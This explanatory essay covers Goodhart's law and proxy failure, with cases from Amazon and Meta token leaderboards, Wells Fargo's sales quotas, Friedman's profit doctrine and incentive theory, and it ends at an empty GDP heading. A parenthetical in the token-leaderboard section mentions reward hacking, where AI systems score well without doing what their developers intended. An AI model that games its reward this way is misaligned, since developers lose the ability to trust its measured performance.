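# Money, formal proof and other measurable goals: why simple measures fail as objectives in complex systems

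## How an easily measured quantity comes to stand in for a goal

Organisations often want things that nobody can measure well, such as good teaching or useful software. So people pick something they can count, like test scores or lines of code, and reward whoever raises it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The problem is old in management and economic policy, and it now matters in AI research too, because engineers train many AI systems to maximise a score.

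### Token rankings at Amazon and Meta

By early 2026, several large technology companies were counting the tokens their employees used. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process, each about four characters long, and a model that does more work uses more of them.

The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published in May 2026, reported that Amazon had set targets for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees told the newspaper that colleagues were raising their token counts by giving needless tasks to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, which they could build with an in-house tool called MeshClaw. Amazon had told employees that the figures would play no part in performance evaluations, but several did not believe this,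 and one said that managers were "looking at it".

Amazon closed one of the rankings, Kirorank, that same month. Employees had created it, and according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the idea had begun with good intentions, but people had inflated their consumption and Amazon was paying for it. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, one of them after managers complained of too little AI use.

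At Meta, too, an employee built a ranking of token use, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models. The journalist Jacqueline Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the company's roughly 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that user's total would have cost Meta about $1.4 million. The ranking listed the 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend", and some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The creator took it down two days after the press found out about it.

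Fairly standard terms describe what went wrong here. The *true goal* is what the people setting an objective want, and it is usually complex and only partly measurable. For Amazon, it is something like software that serves customers well at a reasonable cost. The token count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. A proxy becomes a *target* when somebody attaches rewards, penalties or training to it. Amazon's 80 per cent figure was openly a target. The leaderboard also worked like one, regardless of official policy, because staff believed managers would judge them by it.

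*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise the proxy. The 80 per cent target puts very little pressure on a developer who already opens the tool every Monday. A ranking sets no upper limit, since whoever is second can always use the tool more. AI agents also made it easier to raise the count, because an employee no longer has to sit and type.

*Gaming* means raising the proxy by ways that do not serve the true goal. An engineer at Microsoft described some to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. One was to ask an AI model questions that the internal documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long and burned many more tokens. Another was to have the AI prototype features that the engineer never intended to build. This person did not care about topping any leaderboard and only wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little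 AI. (AI systems also find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted, and researchers call that reward hacking.)

Token counts still carry some information. Munis reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, claimed the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Bosworth has reasons to think so, since Meta is betting heavily on AI, but it is quite plausible that the heaviest users were often people who had found good uses for the tools, at least before anyone ranked them. Once the ranking exists, people who have found no such use join them at the top, and a manager who reads the list cannot tell the two groups apart.

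Nobody has published how much of the consumption was waste. The evidence consists mostly of anonymous interviews, but it is convincing because Amazon's own executives conceded the main point. So gaming took place, and it cost money. There is little evidence either way on whether the rankings also led engineers to write worse software. If they did, that would be *proxy failure*, in which pushing the proxy further harms the true goal.

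In a memo that it circulated to software engineers in September 2026 and published on 27 October, Amazon called token usage, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from 'tokenmaxxing' as AI usage drives up costs* reports that staff may still consult them "with care and judgement". According to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), Amazon objected to turning indicators into targets.

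### Where the idea comes from

*Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), by the management scholar V. F. Ridgway, collects cases in which measuring people's work made the work worse. One public employment agency judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held many and spent too little time finding jobs for applicants. Ridgway doubted that adding measures would solve the problem, because people judged on several measures, or on a weighted composite, still shift their effort towards whatever counts most.

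The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view through evaluating public programmes, in work from *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) to *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law, as stated in 1976, holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in making decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included police who, under political pressure to reduce crime, recorded serious offences as lesser ones, and a contractor in Texarkana who was paid according to pupils' test scores and taught them the answers. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence rather than the test.

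The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) that organizations often get behavior they don't want because they reward it. His examples include orphanages whose budgets depended on how many children lived in them, which gave directors a reason to make adoption difficult.

Goodhart's own contribution, also from 1975, was narrower and more technical. Economists at the Bank of England, where Goodhart worked, had relied on a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down in the early 1970s. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern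 on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern had condensed a line by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting.

People now quote all of these more or less interchangeably, but they make different claims. Goodhart's remark is that a measure stops being as informative as it was once pressure is put on it. Campbell and Kerr also claimed that the pressure does damage. In Campbell's example the police record crimes wrongly, and in Kerr's the children stay in the orphanage. A measure can become uninformative without leaving anyone much worse off, and this fits the reported facts about the token rankings better than Kerr's example does.

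Britain soon ran something close to a national test of Goodhart's remark. In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government, which wanted to bring inflation down, announced a target for sterling M3, a measure of the money supply made up of cash and sterling bank deposits. M3 was meant to grow by 7 to 11 per cent over roughly the next year, but it grew by about 18 or 19 per cent. This was partly because of an earlier control, the "corset", which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks had responded by arranging credit in forms that did not appear on their balance sheets, so M3 had understated the growth of credit. When the authorities abolished the corset in June 1980, this credit returned to the balance sheets and M3 rose sharply. Judged by the target, policy looked far too loose, but the economy was in a deep recession, and retail price inflation fell from about 18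 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983. The government had largely achieved its aim despite missing the target, though with heavy job losses, and by 1987 it had dropped the M3 target. Financial deregulation and high interest rates also changed how much money people chose to keep in the bank, and the old relation would probably have shifted somewhat even if nobody had made M3 a target.

### Why people choose easy measures anyway

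Organisations still run into this problem, although it has been familiar since the 1950s. *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, gives a good account of why. Porter argues that officials use numbers more because outsiders will accept them than because they are accurate, and he describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An expert whom everybody trusts can recommend building a dam on personal judgement, but one who faces suspicious strangers needs a procedure that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

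Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only where the benefits exceeded the costs. At first the engineers had a good deal of freedom in how they counted benefits. But railways and electricity companies opposed particular projects, and rival government agencies wanted to build their own, so the Corps had to defend its figures against people who wanted to find fault with them. As a result, its methods became more uniform and explicit, and cost-benefit analysis grew into a standard technique. Porter contrasts this with the French state engineers of the nineteenth century, who also calculated, but whose prestige let them rely much more on their own discretion. He argues that people adopt strict rules of calculation when their position is too weak for others to take their word.

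An easy measure is attractive for practical reasons. People can use it to compare teams that do quite different work, and an auditor can check it without knowing the trade. A director can hand it down to a manager three levels below and be fairly sure that both mean the same thing by it. Someone whose decision is challenged can point to the figure. A token count does well on all of these, and it already comes with the AI company's bill. Judging whether an engineer's software is any good takes another engineer several hours, and the two may disagree.

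Measures can still be better than unaided judgement, which has well-known failures of its own. Managers promote their friends, and doctors overrate treatments they are used to. An organisation that abandons a flawed measure still cannot observe its true goal directly, so it goes back to somebody's opinion, which may be worse. Every proxy is imperfect, so evaluating one means comparing it with the available alternatives and asking how quickly it gets worse when people optimise for it.

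### How the measure displaces the goal

People who game a measure still know the difference between the number and the goal. The Microsoft engineer knew that the discarded prototypes were useless. But people can also lose sight of the difference, and then catching cheaters won't help because nobody is cheating.

The public-opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described how this happens to an organisation in 1972. Later writers call it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by statistics. Yankelovich set out four steps:

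1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is fine as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important.
4. Say that it does not exist. Yankelovich called this last step "suicide".

The usual example is the body count, the number of enemy dead, which American commanders in Vietnam reported as a sign of progress in a war with no front line to move. Officers had a strong incentive to inflate it. Even an honest count would not have shown what mattered most, which was whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining support and how many losses North Vietnam was willing to bear. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam, and only 2 per cent called the body count a valid way to measure progress. Most of the generals,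 then, had not reached the fourth step. The system went on producing the number despite their doubts, which suggests that an organisation can rely on a measure that few of its people believe in.

Yankelovich's steps only describe the process. Experimental evidence comes from accounting research, where *surrogation* means coming to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler asked participants to play managers carrying out a company's strategy, and based their pay on either one measure of that strategy or several. They then looked at whether participants' decisions served the strategy or merely the measure. Participants paid on a single measure were more likely to act as though it were the strategy than those paid on several, presumably because it is harder to mistake several different numbers for one goal.

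These researchers favour an explanation from the psychology of judgement: people faced with a hard question ("are customers better off?") tend to answer an easier one ("did the survey score go up?") without noticing the switch. In a follow-up a year later, they found that participants who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less. Both studies are role-plays, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a firm where staff have used the same dashboard for ten years. Habit could make the effect larger there, or it could be smaller because experienced staff see the measure go wrong often enough to distrust it.

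Surrogation is a mistake about what a number means. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about a deeper change in a person's values, which Nguyen calls *value capture* in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) and later papers. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a social setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually with numbers attached. The simplified versions then come to dominate the person's reasoning about what to do. For example, a person who takes up exercise for health and pleasure may buy a step counter and end up caring about steps, and a researcher drawn to the field by curiosity may end up caring about citations.

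Nguyen draws on Porter to explain why adopting an institution's measure as one's own goal is bad. Institutions design numbers so that people in distant offices can read them without context, which means removing whatever takes local knowledge to understand. That is reasonable for a form that head office has to read, but the resulting measure is a poor guide to what to care about, because nobody fitted it to the person's own life. Nguyen gives the example of law school rankings, drawing on work by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education to choose a school. With a single published ranking, many assume that the best school is the highest-ranked one that will take them, without working out what they want.

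People often welcome the simplification. Someone with a vague wish to be healthier may do far more for their health by aiming for 10,000 steps than by reflecting on what health means to them. Nguyen accepts much of this. The same book is largely a defence of games, where a clear, artificial score is what makes the activity absorbing and players can stop caring about it afterwards. The worry is about scores that people never set aside because their salary or reputation depends on them. It is unclear how common value capture is, because Nguyen's argument rests on examples and it is difficult to tell from outside whether someone has changed their values or is just responding sensibly to how other people will judge them. The Amazon employees seem to have been doing the latter, as they complained about the ranking while they gamed it.

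### Why money and formal proof are especially attractive

Most proxies are useful for judging only one kind of thing, so waiting times, for example, can't tell us how good a school is. Money and formal proof are more tempting than other measures, for different reasons.

Money puts unlike things on one scale. A company cannot add an hour of an engineer's time to a tonne of steel and a million tokens, but it can add their prices and subtract the total from its revenue to get a single figure that shows whether it made a profit or a loss. Unlike a high token count, a surplus from one activity can be spent on nearly anything else, including things the organisation values for non-financial reasons. This makes it easy to argue that more money will help, whatever the true goal is. But anything without a price, such as clean air in many places or a customer's trust, drops out of the sum unless somebody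 assigns it a number, and assigning an arbitrary number is the second of Yankelovich's steps.

A *formal proof* is written in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every step. A program that does this is called a proof checker. Lean, which is also a programming language, is a widely used one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in Lean, a computer can usually check it in minutes or hours. The result is yes or no, and it doesn't depend on who runs the check or on who or what wrote the proof. It is hard to imagine a better way to persuade strangers who have no reason to trust you, which is the problem Porter describes.

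Formal proof checking also resists the gaming that spoiled the token rankings. An employee can raise a token count by adding rubbish, but adding rubbish to a failed proof will not make the checker accept it unless the checker itself has a bug. However, the checker confirms only that the proof establishes one exact statement, the *specification*. Somebody still has to write that statement, and it may not mean what they intended. A slip in a definition can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial statement, and the checker will accept a proof of that instead. The checker also does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

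## Profit as a company's goal, and the Wells Fargo sales quotas

Profit is a better proxy than a token count, because a company that does needless work has to pay for it, and its profit falls. Suppose a bakery spends $600 on flour, wages and rent and sells its bread for $700. The customers valued the bread at $700 or more, and $600 is roughly what other businesses would have paid for the same flour, labour and premises. The bakery has turned things worth $600 into something worth more. A bakery that loses money does the reverse, and eventually it runs out of money and has to stop.

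### Friedman's argument

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a New York Times Magazine essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a business's social responsibility is to increase its profits. He reasoned that executives work for the shareholders, who mostly want to make money. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, for the good of society, is spending other people's money. The money comes from shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he said was a job for government, not for an unelected executive. He added that shareholders who care about pollution can give their own dividends to that cause.

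The economist Michael Jensen later added the more practical argument that a manager with several goals in effect has none. Someone who has to balance profit against jobs, the environment and the local community can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever goal it served. Judging managers by a single figure makes them easier to hold to account.

Friedman said that companies should pursue profit only within the basic rules of society, in both law and ethical custom. Elrick and Thies, who think critics have used Friedman as a convenient foil, cite a fuller statement of his view from 1962, in which a business must engage in "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

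### When profit-seeking is efficient

Economists have worked out fairly exactly when profit-seeking leads to an outcome that is efficient in the technical sense that no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the modern proofs in 1951.

Suppose everybody buys the best basket of goods they can afford, every company makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand. People own the economy's resources and companies, so their total income equals the value of the resources plus all profits. Now suppose a planner proposes an arrangement that makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new basket must cost more than her income, or she would already have bought it. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have afforded something better. The new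 baskets together therefore cost more than everybody's total income. The resources are the same, so companies could supply these baskets only by making more profit at those prices than they do now. But they already make as much profit as they can, so the planner's arrangement is impossible.

Companies' pursuit of profit is therefore an essential step in the proof, but the proof also relies on several other assumptions:

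- Competition. No company can be big enough to set prices. A monopolist can earn more by selling less at a higher price, even when customers would have paid more than the extra goods cost to make.
- Full information. Buyers have to know what they are getting, or a company can profit from selling them things that they wouldn't want if they understood them.
- No costs to third parties. A factory that poisons a river harms people who are not part of any sale, so the harm does not appear in its accounts.
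- A market for everything that matters. A young worker can't buy insurance against their trade disappearing in thirty years, and people who are not yet born can't bid for anything.

No real economy meets all of the theorem's conditions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, there is generally some tax or subsidy that could, in principle, make everybody better off. The conditions are still useful as a list of places to look for problems. A bakery in a town with four others can probably do little harm by maximising its profit, because its customers understand what they are buying and can shop elsewhere. Maximising profit is less likely to be harmless when a company sells financial products to people who don't read the contract.

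An efficient outcome can also be unfair. If one person owns nearly everything and the rest go hungry, that can still be efficient, because feeding the hungry would leave the owner with less. Profit depends on what people can pay as well as on what they need. Suppose a drug company can develop either a malaria treatment for a million people who can each afford $1, or a baldness treatment for a thousand people who will each pay $5,000. If the costs are the same, the baldness treatment would earn $4 million more in profit. Defenders of profit usually reply that governments should deal with fairness through taxes and redistribution, and leave production to companies. This is a reasonable division of labour where governments do their part.

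It also assumes that companies do not try to change the rules. A company can often raise its profit by lobbying for weaker rules, and a strict profit-maximiser would do so whenever the lobbying cost less than it brought in. Friedman's condition requires companies to obey the rules but is much less clear about what they may do to change them.

### What shareholders want besides money

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), accept that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that this means maximising its share price. Many shareholders care about other people to some degree. Friedman argued that they can act on this with their own money. This works when making money and doing good are separate activities. For example, any shareholder can give to an art museum about as effectively as the company can.

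Leaving shareholders to address harm with their own money does not work when the harm comes from the production itself. Suppose a company saves $1 million by dumping waste in a river, and the waste would cost $5 million to clean up. Shareholders who care about the river could put the extra $1 million in dividends towards the clean-up, but not dumping the waste would cost far less. Hart and Zingales conclude that maximizing market value does not maximize shareholder welfare when shareholders care about others and the harm cannot be separated from the business. In 2019 slides with the same title, Zingales asked whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off unwanted gas at its wells, even if this lowered the value of the company.

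Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on such questions. This deals with Friedman's worry about unelected executives, since the owners make the choice. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* points out that if the owners care only about profit, they will vote the proposal down.

Such votes have some problems. Somebody who owns a millionth of the company loses only $1 by voting to stop the dumping, so the vote is a cheap way to feel virtuous while the other owners bear nearly all of the cost. Fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers, whose views they may not know. People who live by the river and own no shares have no vote at all. But shareholders seem to want more than money. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, argues that shareholder welfare explains why investors increasingly press companies to do things that may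 reduce their market value.

Even for a whole company, profit is a proxy with known gaps. Most employees never see the company's profit and could hardly affect it, so their managers give them smaller targets.

### The cross-selling target at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, built its branch business on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 it published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. The bank's goal was eight, and its slogan for that goal was "Going for Gr-Eight".

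Products per household was a proxy for profit, and profit was a proxy for value to the bank's customers and owners. Both steps were reasonable. A family with its salary, savings and mortgage at one bank is usually profitable and unlikely to leave. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank, it accepted in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016) that cross-selling to satisfied customers is a normal business practice. But products and profit must have been related partly because customers who have money and like their bank buy more products. Opening a third checking account for somebody else does not give them more money or make them like the bank more.

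The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). A law firm working under four of the bank's independent directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for it. The directors had reasons to blame executives. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critique published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls such reports only nominally independent and notes that a shareholder advisory firm had recommended voting against all four directors. However, the report's main facts match what the bank admitted to prosecutors three years later.

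The sales targets came from the head office of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and its head of strategic planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set annual plans that called for selling more products nearly every year. Colleagues called these "50/50 plans" because management expected only half of the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goal down to districts and branches, and managers ranked people against one another at every level. Daily "Motivator" reports showed the rankings, and some managers "lived and died by" them. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet, and each manager had to run through it and write their sales on a whiteboard.

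The bonuses were modest. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Employees whom the bank caught cheating mentioned pressure from managers much more often than bonuses. This explanation is partly self-serving, since it shifts blame to managers, but it is consistent with the small bonuses. From 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, so a banker who missed the goal risked a bad review and perhaps their job.

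### What the staff did

Some staff sold customers products they didn't need. In Arizona, managers taught bankers to open several accounts for the same customer on the same day. Staff also signed up their relatives, and one branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. Other staff opened accounts without asking the customer, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020). They forged signatures, applied for credit cards in customers' names, and made up PINs to activate debit cards that customers hadn't requested.

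The bank also tried to measure quality, and staff gamed those measures too, much as Ridgway had warned in 1956. It tracked how many new accounts customers had "funded" with more than a trivial amount of money, so some bankers moved money from a customer's existing account into the unauthorised one. The bank later called this simulated funding. It also surveyed customers, so some bankers entered false phone numbers for those who might complain or find out about the unauthorised accounts. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. When the bank set a minimum funding rate of 87.5 per cent, Arizona's regional head told a district manager to aim for that minimum rather than 100 per cent, because of the "opportunity costs" of fully funded accounts.

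Opening accounts that nobody used also made the next year's goal harder to meet, because head office set each goal by adding growth to the previous year's sales, including those accounts. A branch that had met its goal with unused accounts had to open at least as many again just to match the previous year's sales.

The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, while the sales goals were getting harder to meet. It had passed 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank eased the goals and began policing sales more closely. Because the bank made both changes at about the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed. "Jump into January", an annual campaign with higher daily targets, provides better evidence of the goals' effect. In every year from 2008, accounts opened in January were funded at a lower rate than those opened in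 an average month. January customers may differ a little from others, but probably not enough to explain this, and the regional managers who complained about the campaign had noticed the same pattern.

All this had little effect on the published number of products per household. When the directors' consultants removed every unfunded account and every account or card that the bank suspected was fake, the figure fell by at most 0.04. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, so few were in the count at any one time. Unused debit cards could stay in it for up to four years, and the SEC found that managers knew that customers had not used as many as 10 per cent of the counted accounts in the past year, so about 90 per cent of the figure came from accounts in use. Its growth was much less reliable. In 2013 the figure rose by 0.11, which the bank announced as a record, but 0.04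 of that came from counting a type of account that it had previously left out, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. A measure can be fairly accurate as a description and still be almost useless for judging improvement, which is what the bank rewarded.

In a 2004 email, Tolstedt warned John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank relying on one metric was "asking for low value, unfunded bad cross sell". The same year an internal investigator reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. But senior managers regarded junk accounts as an unavoidable part of doing business, and Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of branch staff a year for cheating, he and other leaders took it as good news about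 the other 99 per cent. They overlooked the cheats the bank hadn't caught, and the fact that it was dismissing a different 1 per cent each year.

### The accounts, the penalties and the asset cap

Nobody knows exactly how many accounts were fake. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) gives the bank's estimate for May 2011 to July 2015 as 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit cards that "may not have been authorized". The bank's consultants found these by looking for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in and straight out again, so the totals include some accounts that customers had wanted. The CFPB itself put the numbers only at hundreds of thousands of unauthorised deposit accounts and tens of thousands of unauthorised card applications. In 2017 the bank extended its review to cover 2009 to 2016 and raised its estimate to about 3.5 million. According to the Department of Justice's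 *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020), the bank later admitted that staff had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent, starting as far back as 2002.

Between 2011 and 2016 Wells Fargo investigated more than 23,000 employees and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of them from branches. It also took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior executives' pay.

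Wells Fargo paid $185 million in the 2016 settlements: $100 million to the CFPB, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main regulator. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to end the federal criminal and civil cases, including $500 million that the SEC set aside for investors the bank had misled. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if the bank kept to the terms of the settlement for three years.

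The most unusual penalty was a limit on the bank's size. The Federal Reserve, in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. By then regulators had other complaints about the bank, so the quotas were not the only cause of the limit. The limit was $1.95 trillion and lasted until June 2025, as Pete Schroeder and Nupur Anand reported in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 order in March 2026.

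Customers paid only about $2.4 million in fees on the accounts in the bank's first estimate, though some also had their credit ratings damaged and the bank misused their personal information. The owners lost far more. According to the SEC, the bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the 2016 settlements, and that was before the asset cap. Proxy failure therefore occurred at both steps. The extra accounts cost the bank money to run, and pursuing them harmed both the customers and the owners whom profit was supposed to serve.

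The Wells Fargo case is harder to use against Friedman. His rules forbid fraud, which includes forging signatures, and the theorem about efficient markets does not apply either, because the customers did not know what they were getting. But the tellers were pursuing a sales quota rather than profit, and the quota counted forged sales the same as honest ones.

### Why a bonus can make things worse

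Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), give the standard economic model of this problem. They wanted to explain why so many companies pay fixed salaries even when they have good measures of some of the work. Earlier theory implied that bonuses should be common, because it treated a job as a single task. With just two tasks, their model works like this:

1. An employee puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can count and t₂ into one that it can't. Effort is equally tiring in both, so its cost to the employee, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total.
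2. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂), which it may never be able to observe directly.
3. It observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ².
4. It pays a salary β plus a bonus α for each unit of x.
5. The employee dislikes uncertain pay, to a degree r. The whole deal is therefore worth β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ² to them, where the last term is the cost of the risk.
6. The employer chooses the α that makes the joint gain, B − C − ½rα²σ², as large as possible, knowing that the employee will then choose t₁ and t₂ to suit themselves. The salary β drops out, since it only moves money from one to the other.

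If the counted task were the whole job, some bonus would nearly always be worth paying, and the employer would only have to decide how much risk to put on the employee. But the job also includes an uncounted task, and an extra hour is equally tiring on either one but earns the employee α only on the counted task. So if α is even slightly above zero, the employee does no uncounted work.

Suppose a bank clerk is happy to work ten hours a day for a salary of $150. The clerk spends some hours opening accounts, which the bank counts, and the others helping people work out which account they need, which it doesn't count. Each task is useless without the other, and the bank's gain is $10 times the counted hours times the uncounted hours. The bank then offers a bonus of $1 for each counted hour.

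| Counted hours | Uncounted hours | Gain to employer | Pay on flat salary | Pay with $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $250 | $150 | $155 |
| 7 | 3 | $210 | $150 | $157 |
| 9 | 1 | $90 | $150 | $159 |
| 10 | 0 | $0 | $150 | $160 |

On the flat salary, the employee earns the same however they divide the day, so they may as well split it evenly, as the employer asks. The employer makes a $100 profit. With the bonus, each hour moved to the counted task earns the employee another dollar, so they spend all ten hours on it, and the employer pays $160 for work that is worth nothing. A bonus of one cent would have the same effect. A bonus large enough to get 12 hours out of the employee would not help either, because 12 times zero is zero. The employer does best by offering no bonus, even if the employee doesn't mind risk at all.

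Real people are less extreme, because most of them care somewhat about doing the job properly. Suppose that departing from an even split by h hours bothers the employee as much as losing h² dollars. A bonus of $2 an hour then moves only one hour to the counted task, and the employer's gain falls from $250 to $240. A bonus of $10 an hour still moves all five uncounted hours, and the gain falls to zero. Professional pride therefore protects the uncounted work only when the bonus is small. Threatening to sack people who miss their numbers works like a very large bonus, which may be why the $250 payments at Wells Fargo are a poor guide to how much pressure staff felt.

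The result also depends on the uncounted work being essential. If each counted hour were worth $30 regardless of the rest of the job, and a bonus of $2 an hour persuaded the employee to work 12 hours instead of 10, the employer would pay $24 in bonuses for $60 of extra work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that, in general, a bonus for one task becomes less attractive the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the same person's time.

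They point to some pay patterns that fit the model. Franchisees keep most of what their shops earn, while managers of identical company-owned shops often get no incentive pay. A freelance writer may be paid by the word, while a staff reporter on the same paper gets a salary. Both patterns have other possible explanations, so this is fairly weak support. Besides flat pay, the model suggests putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and paying bonuses only in the first. That would be awkward in a bank branch, where selling a customer an account and advising them on whether they need it are parts of the same conversation.

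The model mainly describes how people divide their attention, but most of the misconduct at Wells Fargo was worse than neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for measures that employees can raise by doing things the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounts. Opening an unauthorised account is another example, since it takes a few minutes and counts the same as an honest sale. The SEC found that by about 2010 many people in the bank thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products customers wanted, so cheating was becoming easier relative to honest selling just as managers were pushing harder. The model does not predict who will cheat, which depends on conscience and the chance of getting caught.

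Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in October 2016. It made base salary a larger part of branch pay and tied the remaining bonuses to customer service and long-term relationships, changes roughly in the direction that Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. But these measures are also proxies, and the bank's staff had already shown that they could falsify a customer survey.

### Where paying for output works

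Paying people for what they produce can work very well when one measure covers most of the job. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), a study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite switched its fitters from hourly pay to a payment for each windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. It made the change area by area over 19 months, so Lazear could compare fitters on the new system with fitters still on the old one.

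Output per worker rose by about 44 per cent. Roughly half of this came from the same fitters each installing about 22 per cent more glass. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since fast fitters now had more reason to join the company and stay. The fitters' pay rose by about 10 per cent, so they and the company shared the gain. This was one company and not a randomised experiment, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance or to some other change on the same timetable.

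Installers could have worked faster at the expense of quality, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. But a badly fitted windscreen leaks or breaks, and the customer brings it back. Safelite could look up who had fitted it, and that installer had to replace it in their own time and pay for the new glass. At Wells Fargo, a customer might never learn that the unauthorised account existed, and the bank usually closed it within three months if nobody put money in it.

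## GDP as a country's goal

Gross domestic product (GDP) plays roughly the same role for a country as profit does for a company. It uses market prices to put everything the country produces on one scale, so, like profit, it leaves out things without a price. Few governments literally try to maximise GDP, but many set targets for its growth, and voters and lenders judge governments by it.

### What GDP adds up

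GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5. Adding up the three sales would give $8 and count the wheat three times. Statisticians instead sum each business's *value added*, which is its sales minus what it bought from other businesses. That gives $1 + $1 + $3 = $5, the price of the bread.

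To find out whether a country is producing more or just charging more, statisticians adjust GDP for inflation, which gives *real* GDP. This requires reliable price data, which many developing countries lack, as Henderson, Storeygard and Weil point out in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*. Comparing countries also requires a common set of prices, because the same haircut costs far less in Delhi than in Zurich.

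Some output has no market price. Statisticians often value a state school at what it costs to run, so GDP may not change if its pupils learn more for the same money. Free online services add little to GDP however much people use them.

### What GDP leaves out

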